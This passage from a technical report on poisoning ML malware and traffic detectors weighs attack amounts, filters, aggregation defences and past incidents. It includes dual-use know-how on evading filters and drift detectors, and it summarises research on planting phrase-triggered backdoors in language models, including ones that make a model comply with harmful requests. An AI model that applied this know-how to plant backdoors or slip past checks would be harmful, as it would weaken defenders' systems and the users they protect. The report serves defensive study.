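The main backdoor experiments on malware and network traffic used harmless samples labeled benign as the poison. A honeypot's default rule never assigns that label. Its default label, malicious, would teach the detector to associate the backdoor pattern with malware, making the attacker's own files easier to catch.

Both malware studies assume that the attacker uses public upload services, where antivirus products would not flag the marked programs. In a small test of this, Severi and colleagues took the harmless programs they had managed to mark, ran them in a sandbox and scanned them with two antivirus products. None of the programs' labels changed. A honeypot could add such files to the benign data only if the pipeline relabelled unflagged captures as benign. To poison the traffic detectors, the attacker would need to control a machine inside the monitored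 network, because the poison has to be part of that network's ordinary traffic.

A more recent experiment put malware into the benign data. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used automated tools to alter real Windows malware until a detector classed it as benign. They then mixed some of the altered files into the training data of a new detector based on boosted trees. These files made up between 0.1% and 20% of the data, and the researchers labelled anything from none to all of them benign. They trained 99 detectors on each of two malware collections, one sorted by family and the other by type.

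On the collection sorted by family, 26.1% of the altered malware got past the detector when the training data contained no poison. When altered files made up 0.5% of that data and all had a false benign label, 92.8% got past. The detector's combined score for precision and detection on ordinary files was 0.996 before and after the poisoning.

Altered malware with the correct label had the opposite effect. When at most 10% of the added files were mislabelled, the detector generally caught altered malware better than if it had seen none. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it did worse at every poisoning share the researchers tried. On the other collection, adding altered files still helped when 20% of them were mislabelled, and in some cases when 30% were.

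An attacker who sent this kind of malware to a honeypot would therefore probably strengthen the detector if the files kept the default label. The 92.8% result requires a labeller that mislabels the altered files, such as an existing detector whose labels are used to train the next one. Košťál and Jureček simulated such a labeller by assigning the wrong labels themselves.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% probably overstates the danger to a well-trained detector. The researchers think their detector had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a narrow set of files. It caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. Without poisoning, 72.9% of altered malware already got past the detector trained on that more varied collection, so poisoning had less room to increase the rate. The poison and the test samples also came from the same tools, which favours the attacker. Dolejš and colleagues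 found that detection of malware in general fell by less than nine percentage points with a much larger share of mislabelled malware, 2.85%.

### Moving the centre of an anomaly detector

Some network monitors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs too much from it. Their training data has no labels, so an attacker only needs to send traffic that the monitor accepts. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much traffic an attacker must send to shift a simple detector of this kind.

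The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point and keeps the average of the points it has learned from as its centre, *c*. It flags a new point if its distance from *c* is greater than a fixed radius *r*, and otherwise learns from it. In one version, the detector gives each new point *x* a fixed weight of 1/*n*, so the new centre is

*c*′ = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies outside the radius. The best point to send lies on the straight line from the centre towards the attack, at exactly distance *r*, because that is the farthest point the detector will still accept. Each such point moves the centre by *r*/*n*. If the attacker sends all the traffic, moving the centre by *D* times the radius takes

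*D* × *n*

points. The cost grows only in proportion to the distance.

A detector that remembers everything is much harder to move. Its *n* grows with every point it receives, so each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting from *n* points, the attacker needs about

*n*(e^*D* − 1)

more. Kloft and Laskov credit earlier work by Nelson and Joseph with the finding that the cost grows exponentially in this case. For *n* = 1,000, the two formulas give:

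| Distance of the attack from the original centre | Distance the centre must move | Points needed, fixed *n* | Points needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*r* | 1*r* | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3*r* | 2*r* | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 6*r* | 5*r* | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

Keeping all the data has a price, since the detector also becomes slow to adapt when legitimate traffic changes.

In practice, the attacker rarely sends all the traffic. Let *v* be the fraction of points that come from the attacker, and suppose that legitimate traffic stays centred on the original *c*. The attacker's points push the centre away, while legitimate points pull it back more strongly the farther it has moved. With fixed *n*, the two forces balance on average when the centre has moved by

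*v*/(1 − *v*)

times the radius. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 5% of the radius, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 2*r*, as in the second row of the table, the attacker would have to send two thirds of all traffic.

This limit holds only while the detector keeps learning from legitimate traffic. If the centre moves so far that the detector starts to reject legitimate points, those points stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse an attacker who must keep the false alarm rate below a set level. They conclude that limits on the attacker's share of traffic and on false alarms can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. Their tests on real web traffic and exploits agreed with the theory.

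A company's own network gives the defender this protection as long as the attacker's share of the traffic stays small, but a honeypot may not. If an operator trained an anomaly detector on honeypot traffic to distinguish unusual attacks from routine ones, a single attacker could easily send most of the training data.

### Share or absolute number

For the anomaly detector with fixed *n*, the attacker is limited by their share of traffic and cannot get around this by sending more points over a longer time. Experiments with language models suggest a different rule, that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other partners trained 72 models from scratch, with between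 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and only 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In smaller experiments with backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

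If malware detectors followed the same rule, a larger training set would give no protection. According to Severi and colleagues, security vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. In their own training set, a 1% share was 6,000 files. In a training set of 100 million, it would be a million files, more than 160 times as many as the attacker would need if the number stayed fixed at 6,000.

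There are several reasons why the result may not carry over:

- The language-model attackers could write whatever they liked in the poisoned documents, whereas a planted program has to run.
- A rare phrase almost never appears in clean text, so more clean text brings few examples that contradict the backdoor. Ordinary malware may well share some of the feature values in a detector's backdoor, and a larger training set would then contain more such malware with the correct label.
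- Souly and colleagues suspect that a language model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. Boosted trees do not learn in such steps. Their settings can also require a minimum number of samples behind each rule, and Košťál and Jureček tried minimums of 50, 100 and 200.
- Larger language models can learn from fewer examples, which may cancel out the extra clean data. A detector often stays the same size as its training set grows. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text and found similar results.

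The second reason is weaker if the attacker can choose an unusual combination of values. When Severi and colleagues picked each feature separately, three or four were enough to make a combination that no clean file had. More clean files would add few counterexamples to such a pattern, so the number of poisoned samples might matter more than their share of the data.

The detector experiments don't settle whether a backdoor's effect depends on the number of poisoned files or their share of the training data. All the EMBER backdoor tests used the same 600,000 training samples, so doubling the number of poisoned files also doubled their share. The same researchers' tests on other file types used smaller collections. A 1.5% share of poisoned PDF documents (at most 150 files) reduced detection of marked malware to 21.1%, and a 2% share of poisoned Android apps (at most about 2,600) reduced it to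 42.9%. Similar shares had large effects despite very different numbers of files, but the models, features and patterns also differed, so this is weak evidence that the share determines the effect.

When a training set is small, the share of it that must be poisoned can also seem harder to reach than it is. For one of the smaller traffic datasets in the 2023 study, 0.1% would have been a single data point.

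Until someone tests directly whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the training data, an assessor should calculate how many samples the attacker would need in each case. An operator can narrow the range by using a private copy of the pipeline to train on increasing amounts of clean data, with the number of marked samples held constant, and checking whether the backdoor weakens.

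### Amounts by aim and label

The table brings together the amounts for different aims. Its last column assumes a honeypot that stores the sample and labels every capture malicious.

| Study | Attacker's aim | Poison and its label | Amount | Result | Could the honeypot supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | False alarm on one chosen app | Near-copies of the app, falsely labelled malicious | 5 apps (0.015%) | Four of five models flagged the app in every run | Yes |
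| Lan and colleagues | General damage | Harmless apps, falsely labelled malicious | 1,643 apps (5%) | Neural network's detection fell from 90.3% to 77.7% | Yes |
| Perdisci and colleagues | Useless worm signatures | Harmless flows, falsely labelled suspicious | Two thirds of the suspicious pool | All three kinds of signature failed in most runs | Yes |
| Košťál and Jureček | Missed malware that evasion tools have altered | Altered malware, falsely labelled benign | 0.5% | Evasion rose from 26.1% to 92.8% | No |
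| Severi and colleagues | Backdoor, all features editable | Marked harmless programs, correctly labelled benign | 3,000 files (0.5%) | Boosted trees caught 10.1% of marked malware with an eight-feature pattern | No |
| Severi and colleagues | Backdoor, 17 features editable | Marked harmless programs, correctly labelled benign | 6,000 files (1%) | Boosted trees caught 44.6% to 83.2% of marked malware | No |
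| Shapira and colleagues | Hiding one marked malicious file | Marked harmless programs, correctly labelled benign | 45,000 to 52,000 files (7.5% to 8.7%) | No detection | No |
| Severi and colleagues | Backdoor in a traffic detector | Marked harmless traffic, correctly labelled benign | 0.5% | Over 80% of marked botnet samples passed the boosted trees | No |
| Kloft and Laskov | Acceptance of an attack at distance 3*r* | Unlabelled points that the detector accepts | 2,000 points for *n* = 1,000, with no other traffic | The detector accepts the attack | Only if the detector learns from honeypot traffic |

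An attacker could also use a honeypot to carry out the attack in the table that needs the fewest poisoned samples. An assessor whose pipeline applies the default label should therefore worry more about false alarms on a particular program than about backdoors.

These amounts are for poison already in the training set, so an attacker has to send more if some is lost on the way. Attackers in the laboratory also tend to know more than real ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the exact state of the detector at every moment. In the traffic experiments, the attacker had a sample of data from the victim's network. Severi and colleagues' malware attacks all required knowledge of the detector's features, which a vendor can keep secret. With that knowledge and a 1% share, their unrestricted attacker hid nearly all marked malware from the boosted trees, but their most restricted attacker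 reduced detection by only about 11%.

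## Filtering samples and limiting the damage

An operator can run several checks on samples before training and limit the influence of any planted samples that get through. Every check discards some legitimate data, takes time or reduces accuracy, and attackers can respond to each one.

### Duplicates, caps and delay

Removing exact copies achieves little, because changing one byte is enough to make a copy count as a different file. Near-duplicate removal uses a similarity hash, a short code that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. Dolejš and colleagues used one to filter their collection of Windows programs down to 104,866 files. They made their poisoned files afterwards and don't describe filtering them the same way, so their results don't show how many poisoned files this method would have removed.

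An attacker who relies on near-copies, such as the TikTok variants, can evade hash comparison by giving each file different filler. The hash covers the whole file but the detector uses only the features, so two files can have very different hashes and almost identical features. Comparing the features as well would catch these files, but it would also discard more genuine malware, since real families consist largely of near-copies too.

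A cap limits how many samples the pipeline accepts from one sender. If the cap is *c* samples a week and the attacker is willing to spend *w* weeks, planting *N* samples takes

*N* / (*c* × *w*)

senders. With a cap of ten a week, an attacker who wants 6,000 files in the training set within 12 weeks needs 50 senders. That is a small obstacle where a sender is just a network address, and no obstacle at all to someone planting five files. Capping whole blocks of related addresses makes extra senders more expensive. The operator also has to exempt or raise the limit for partners who legitimately supply thousands of files, and those partners' feeds may contain the attacker's files.

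A cap on each cluster of similar samples limits how much that cluster can influence the detector, however many senders the attacker has. It also limits what the detector learns from a real outbreak, when thousands of similar files arrive at once. The poisoning experiments by Lan and colleagues, Severi and colleagues, and Dolejš and colleagues don't measure the benefit of caps on senders or clusters.

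Holding samples back for some weeks gives antivirus products time to detect new malware, so fewer malicious files end up in the benign data. It also lets the operator review a month's samples together, which may reveal a group of files from previously unknown senders. However, an attacker who plans ahead can send the files earlier. Delay also doesn't help against label spoofing, because antivirus products detect the inserted file from the first day.

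The drawback of delay is that the detector trains on older malware. Judging by Joyce and colleagues' results, a month's wait seems acceptable for known families but less so for new ones. In the meantime, an operator can block a fresh capture by its exact fingerprint, after checking that it isn't a known legitimate program.

### A filter before training

The ingestion filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested consists of three small detectors. One examines how often each byte value occurs in a file, another the file's strings and the libraries it uses, and the third its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three classify it the same way.

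The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware but kept only 84.5% of clean files. The structural detector alone stopped 94.2%, while the other two stopped 25.0% and 18.4%. Nearly all the protection came from the structural detector, so an attacker who could alter files without disturbing their structure would face a much weaker filter.

Suppose 10,000 files arrive and 600 are poisoned. At these rates, about 26 poisoned and 7,943 clean files enter the training set, so the poisoned share falls from 6% to 0.3%. The filter also holds back about 1,457 clean files. If only ten of the 10,000 files are poisoned, it holds back about 1,548 clean ones, and a person reviewing the held files would open roughly 160 clean files for every poisoned one. The clean files held back are probably not a random sample, because the three detectors are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar software.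 Discarding these files would leave the training data short of the new programs that retraining is meant to cover.

The attacker can also send more files. If 4.4% get through, the attacker must send about 2,300 to plant 100, and caps and duplicate removal become more useful at that volume.

The 95.6% figure is for the most heavily altered files, which were not the most damaging. The researchers altered the files by adding entries to a program's list of imported functions, by adding sections, or both. The table shows what happened when the altered malware entered the training data with a benign label.

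| Alteration | Poisoning share | Malware caught | False positive rate | Area under the ROC curve | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.60 |
| Imports only | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.79 |
| Sections only | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.67 |
| Both, light | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.68 |
| Both, medium | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 | 0.70 |
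| Both, heavy | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.70 |

The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen benign one, hardly changed in any run. The higher cut-off therefore probably explains part of the lost detection. The researchers tuned the detector for few false alarms, and malware wrongly labelled benign tends to score high, so these files may have forced the cut-off up. If so, an operator could recover part of the loss by setting the cut-off on benign files from a trusted source, which Dolejš and colleagues did not try.

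Two results point to the false labels as the cause of the damage. Performance stayed stable when the labels were correct, and the imports-only change made the attacker's own model switch its classification to benign for just 2.9% of the malware it had detected. Most of the files in that batch that the model classified as benign had therefore been classified that way before anyone altered them. Unaltered malware that is hard to detect might do similar harm if a pipeline labelled it benign.

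The researchers say the structural detector spots import changes easily, but the 95.6% figure wasn't measured on that batch. They also call the evaluation preliminary because it used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. Execution monitoring can filter captured network attacks.

### Choosing samples for people to inspect

Many pipelines use a drift detector, a program that finds samples unlike the training data, to choose which samples analysts inspect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. In most of their tests, an analyst inspects the month's 500 most unusual files, or about 8% of 6,212 files for their Windows data. Marked malware succeeds only if the classifier labels it benign and it is not among those 500.

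One of the drift detectors they tested, CADE, uses an auto-encoder to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers, which serve as coordinates. Training pulls files of the same class together, pushes the two classes apart, and teaches the auto-encoder to reconstruct the original features from the coordinates. CADE then compares a file's distance from each class's centre with the typical distance for that class, and treats the file as drifting if it is unusually far from both centres.

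The poison again consists of marked harmless programs with true labels. Yang and colleagues found that adding more of these files can lower the attacker's overall success. They attribute this to the auto-encoder, which has to keep the marked files distinguishable to reconstruct them but has little room to do so near the benign centre. As the number of marked files grows, the auto-encoder moves files with the pattern outwards. Malware that carries the pattern then also lies far from the centre, so CADE selects it for inspection.

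The measured distances support this only in some settings. In the Windows tests with eight coordinates, when the attacker had designed the pattern on an auto-encoder of the same size, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance from the benign centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a pattern designed on an ordinary classifier, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. It also fell when the defender's auto-encoder had 128 coordinates, whichever of the three models the attacker had used. On Android data, even the larger auto-encoder moved some marked files outwards. Operators therefore can't rely on larger attacks being easier to detect, although adding more poison does carry that risk for the attacker.

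These tests also show that poisoning may add little. The strongest pattern got all the Windows malware past an unpoisoned classifier. With a weaker pattern, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate against the classifier from 77.7% to 85.5%. When evasion works this well without poisoning, the drift detector is the main remaining obstacle.

The choice of drift detector matters too. Transcendent, the other one in the study, measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes. Transcendent therefore treats malware deep on the benign side as normal, even if it is far enough from the benign centre for CADE to select it. Running both would make the attacker satisfy two tests, but it would also take more of the analysts' time.

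Inspection can let poisoned files in as well as keep them out. In this pipeline, the most unusual-looking files enter the next training set, so a marked harmless program may get in because it looks odd. Yang and colleagues assume that people give every such file its true label but don't notice the mark. An analyst who only decides whether the file is malicious or benign will correctly label it benign. Analysts would be more likely to notice the pattern if they were shown groups of files that share an unexplained feature.

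An attacker could also fill the inspection queue with odd but harmless files. If 500 of them rank as the most unusual of the month, nobody examines the new malware. Limiting how many places one sender or cluster can take in the queue would reduce this risk.

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, try to separate poisoned samples from genuine drift by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a sample's features and watching how the model's score changes. Noise that damages a backdoor pattern can reverse the model's classification, so they expect samples carrying the pattern to change most, drifting samples less and familiar samples least. The amount of noise matters because too little leaves the pattern intact and too much disturbs every sample. They call their results preliminary, but the method would suit the small set of files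 a drift detector has already flagged.

### Removing outliers

An outlier filter removes samples that lie too far from the rest of their class. Paudice and colleagues trained one filter for each class on data they trusted, then discarded any new sample whose distance from its trusted neighbours was greater than that of nearly all trusted samples. In a test with spam, poison equal to 20% of the training set raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter reduced it to 11.4%. In a test with handwritten digits, the same amount of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a filter reduced it to 7.9%.

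The attack in these tests was easy to catch because it placed samples wherever they did the most damage, without trying to make them look normal. Ordinary samples with switched labels did less damage but were much harder to detect. The filter also had plenty of trusted data, with as many examples as the classifier. Collecting that much would be expensive for a security company, since experts have to check each file. If the attacker can get samples into the trusted set, the filter will learn from poisoned data.

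Severi and colleagues tested three outlier filters on their backdoored Windows programs. The first searches for tight clusters, which the marked files should form. The second, called spectral signatures, removes the 15% of samples farthest along the main direction in which the data vary. The third, an isolation forest, removes samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. All three used only the 32 most important features. The table gives results for boosted trees with 6,000 marked files in the training set. For the simple pattern, the attacker picks each feature value separately, while the blended pattern uses values that occur together in real benign programs.

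| Pattern | Filter | Marked files removed | Clean benign files removed | Marked malware caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 0 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Simple | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74.2% |
| Simple | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 71.2% |
| Simple | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| Blended | None | 0 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Blended | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
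| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

The isolation forest had to be restricted to the important features, because on the full set it detected only about 1% of marked files. With that restriction, it removed every file with the simple pattern, along with under 4% of the clean benign files, but it found almost none with the blended pattern. However, the blended backdoor was much weaker even before any filtering, so an attacker limited to the features that are easy to edit had to choose between a strong backdoor and a hidden one.

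Filtering can also do harm. In one test with a neural network, the clustering filter discarded 137,597 clean files, and detection of marked malware fell from 41.0% to 35.1%.

Outlier filters, like the neighbour check tried against label spoofing, can miss planted samples that resemble one another. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) therefore judge whole clusters instead of single samples. They group the benign training data by its most important features, score the clusters in repeated rounds and isolate the suspicious ones. They report that the method, which needs no trusted data, cut attack success by up to 90% at poisoning rates of up to 5%, with few false alarms. It is designed for backdoors whose poison is among the benign samples, so it would not look for harmless programs that a honeypot has labelled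 malicious.

### Limiting what one sample can change

Partition aggregation limits the influence of each poisoned sample without trying to recognise poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate slices and train one model on each. The models then vote on every new file. A hash of each sample determines its slice, so adding or removing one sample changes only one slice, one model and at most one vote.

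Suppose 1,001 models vote on a file, with 621 calling it malicious and 380 benign. Each vote that switches reduces the lead of 241 by two. After 120 switches, the count is 501 to 500 and the verdict stands, but one more would reverse it. The guarantee is half the lead, rounded down:

(621 − 380) / 2 = 120.5, so 120 samples

The guarantee holds whatever the 120 samples contain and however the pipeline labelled them. Each insertion or removal counts as one change, so altering a sample already in the training set counts as two. An attacker working through a honeypot can only insert samples, so the guarantee covers the full 120.

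Small targeted attacks fall well within this limit. In the example, five planted variants of a program can switch at most five votes, leaving at least 616 against 385. The verdict stays the same even if the poison completely corrupts those five models.

If an attacker floods the training set with poisoned files, most or all of the models train on some of them. For example, if 6,000 of 600,000 files are poisoned, each of the 1,001 slices gets about six, or about 1% of its files. The majority vote may still be correct, but this is not guaranteed. Even a unanimous verdict changes if more than half the models switch their votes. To guarantee a unanimous verdict against 6,000 inserted files, the operator would need at least 12,001 models, each trained on about 50 files.

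Models trained on such small slices are weak. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on images. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed verdict.

| Images | Slices | Images per slice | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
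| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small colour photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

For the digits, voting made up for most of the models' weakness. The photographs are harder to learn from, and more slices reduced both accuracy and the guarantee. Severi and colleagues (2024) reject certified defences for security products because they lose too much accuracy, and customers tolerate very few false alarms. They also note that malicious samples are often too scarce to divide many times. If a new family is known from 40 files, at most 40 of 1,001 models are trained on an example, and the others can detect the family only by its resemblance to older malware.

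An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more than a simple majority, such as flagging a file only if at least 700 of the 1,001 models classify it as malicious. A legitimate program with 380 malicious votes then stays unflagged even if 319 votes switch, compared with 120 under a simple majority. But malware with 621 malicious votes now goes undetected, and malware with 750 stays flagged only if no more than 50 votes switch. This setting would suit an operator who mainly fears planted false alarms.

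*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers backdoors provided that the marked file would not already fool an ensemble trained on clean data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Windows pattern got all malware past an unpoisoned classifier, which suggests that this condition can fail.

Later work has improved the method only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample in several models, so each model has more training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition aggregation combined with the learner that needs the least data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. That factor can still be large in practice.

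Files could also be assigned to slices by sender instead of individually. Each sender could then affect only one vote, so the 621 to 380 verdict would withstand 120 hostile senders, however many files each one sent. The slices would be uneven, and the protection would depend on how hard it is for an attacker to create new identities. Levine and Feizi did not test this arrangement.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, estimate how likely each sample is to be poisoned and use that estimate to assign it to a slice. They report better protection against switched labels than existing ensembles, even with a moderate number of models, provided the training set is already robust enough. However, each sample's estimate depends on the rest of the training set, so a planted sample could move others into different slices. The simple argument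 that a planted sample changes only one vote therefore no longer applies.

### Checking the detector before release

The last check compares the retrained detector with the previous one on a trusted test set. The operator should collect this set without using any open channel and never train on it. If the test files come from the same honeypots and upload feeds as the training data, they may have the same false labels, and a poisoned detector could score well by repeating them.

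The imports-only run by Dolejš and colleagues shows why one summary figure is not enough. An operator who looked only at the area under the curve would have released a detector that missed nearly three times as much malware as before. The amount of missed malware alone would not have revealed the fall in false alarms or the change in the cut-off. Comparing both detectors at the same false positive rate distinguishes a worse ranking of samples from a shifted cut-off.

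The test set must also be large enough to show changes in the error rates that matter. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with 5,000 benign files would show about ten false alarms instead of five, which could be chance. With 50,000 files, it would show about 100 instead of 50, which is a clear difference.

Average error rates do not reveal an attack on one program. To detect one, the operator can keep a list of the programs whose blocking would cause the most trouble, obtain them directly from their publishers, and run every new detector on them. This takes little effort and catches the false alarm that a few planted variants can cause. An attacker can avoid this check by targeting a program that is not on the list.

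A backdoor is harder to find this way, because no file in the trusted set carries the pattern. One response is to retrain every detector to erase any backdoor. In a 2024 study, Severi and colleagues tried this with selective amnesia, which trains a neural network on random labels until it can no longer perform its task or respond to the backdoor, then retrains it for the task on trusted data. On a detector of botnet traffic, a trusted set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely. For a training set of 600,000 files, experts would have to verify 30,000 files to reach 5%.

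If a release turns out to be poisoned, the operator needs the previous detector and a record of each sample's source, arrival date and label history. With these, they can restore the old version, remove all samples from the suspect senders and retrain.

### Testing a pipeline without contaminating others

A team can measure how well most of these defences work by sending harmless marked samples through an isolated copy of its own pipeline. The copy must have the same code and settings as the original and a snapshot of its training data, but no connection through which samples can leave. Such connections include automatic forwarding to partners, uploads to scanning services and the reporting functions of antivirus products, and any one left active could put the test files into other companies' training data.

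The test can then proceed as follows:

1. The team writes harmless programs, or uses ones it has permission to alter, and gives each an inactive mark such as a unique unused string. It records every file's fingerprint and prepares an equal number of unmarked files for comparison.
2. It sends the files to test honeypots on a private network and counts how many survive storage, duplicate removal, caps and the ingestion filter.
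3. It labels the files with offline copies of antivirus products or replays votes recorded earlier for similar files. Uploading the test files to a shared service would give other pipelines the same samples.
4. It retrains the detector several times with different numbers of marked samples, and again with the unmarked ones. Differences that appear only with the marked samples are effects of the mark.
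5. It tests each detector on the trusted set and the list of important programs, then deletes the copy and searches the production data for the recorded fingerprints.

The team can carry out every step without new malware. It can change labels or feature values directly in the copied training data to see how a false label or a backdoor would affect the detector, as Lan and colleagues did with labels. This doesn't test whether a real file could produce those features, so it gives an upper estimate of the danger.

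The number of test files limits what the team can conclude. If a filter stops all 300 marked files, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such files would get through. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 could still plant nearly 100, far more than an attack on a single program may need. The estimate also applies only to files like those in the test. A team that marks its files with one obvious string learns little about an attacker whose files blend in, so it should repeat the test with marks that are harder for its outlier filters to detect.

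## Comparing with recorded incidents

Security companies have described planted samples in their incoming data going back to about 2009. They can see what arrived and how their own products reacted, but they seldom publish how they train their detectors. Their reports can therefore give good evidence that somebody planted samples and that vendors mislabelled them, without showing whether a trained detector changed.

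### Ransomware variants that would not run

In 2020, MITRE, a US research organisation, added a case from the security company McAfee to its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In *added VirusTotal case-study*, keithmanville (2020) describes how McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples of it to an upload service within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that somebody had turned one original into many variants with a tool that rewrites program code.

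Several vendors labelled the variants as members of that ransomware family. keithmanville writes in one place that the variants would not always run and in another that most would not. Variants that cannot run cannot lock files, so the label was wrong for them if it was meant to identify working ransomware, but defensible if it only meant that the code came from that family.

The catalogue entry also claims that the variants poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise the family. It doesn't identify a model or include test results from before and after, so the damage is inferred from the labels. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a record of the same case in a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists VirusTotal as the affected system and doesn't identify a model either. Košťál and Jureček's experiments suggest that the variants could even have helped, since correctly labelled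 altered malware generally made their detector better at catching such files, though their altered files came from different tools.

Nobody has identified the uploader or established a motive. A malware author or a researcher might have produced the same files while testing whether antivirus products still recognised the rewritten code.

### Vendors that copied one another's verdicts

Antivirus companies have shown how a false label can spread. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

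Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them. It uploaded all 20 again over the following days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Securelist acknowledges that aggressive heuristics (rules that flag files that look suspicious) probably caused some of these detections. Results for the other ten files could have shown how many, but the article doesn't give them.

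In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), ESET, a competitor of Kaspersky, objected to the experiment. It pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had only called them suspicious, and only in its online scanner. It added that a vendor might copy a detection at first and withdraw it after an analyst had examined the file, so a count taken on one day could exaggerate the problem.

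A journalist also reported that at least two products now flagged a trivial new program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET wondered whether vendors had responded to the false detections by writing a rule against that compiler's output. If so, false labels on ten files had changed the verdict on a file outside the experiment, which is the aim of poisoning. But nobody tested this explanation, and the rule might have existed before the experiment.

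Dr.Web, another Russian company, ran a different test at least three years before its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them immediately, and half the products did a week later. Dr.Web itself had never flagged the files, so the first seven products can't have copied its verdict, and the modification may have triggered their detections. Only the later increase suggests copying, and the account rests on Sharov's recollection of two files.

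These experiments show a risk in any pipeline that labels files by counting votes. Two products from unrelated companies can use different technology and still give the same wrong verdict because one copied the other. The 30-day delay used by Joyce and colleagues gives antivirus products time to recognise new malware, but it can make this problem worse by also giving a false verdict time to spread.

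The problem may have shrunk since then. In SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors* (2015), John Hawes of the antivirus testing organisation Virus Bulletin said that false alarms used to spread quickly between products in its tests. He thought this had declined considerably in the previous year or two as vendors improved their automation.

### Clean programs altered to trigger alarms

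On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs, including an installer for a Brother printer. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who both worked at Microsoft, report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They found that hundreds of altered clean files had entered the company's automated systems a day earlier. Somebody had inserted into them fragments of detection patterns used by Microsoft and other vendors, much as Lan and colleagues later did with known malware and Android apps.

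*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the slides for Batchelder and Jia's 2013 talk, explains what went wrong. About 300 such files arrived through VirusTotal between 6 March and 12 April, and many vendors flagged them and passed them on. Microsoft's automation took them for disguised malware and wrote a signature based on code from the clean part of a file, so it also matched the genuine program. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures also had a false alarm.

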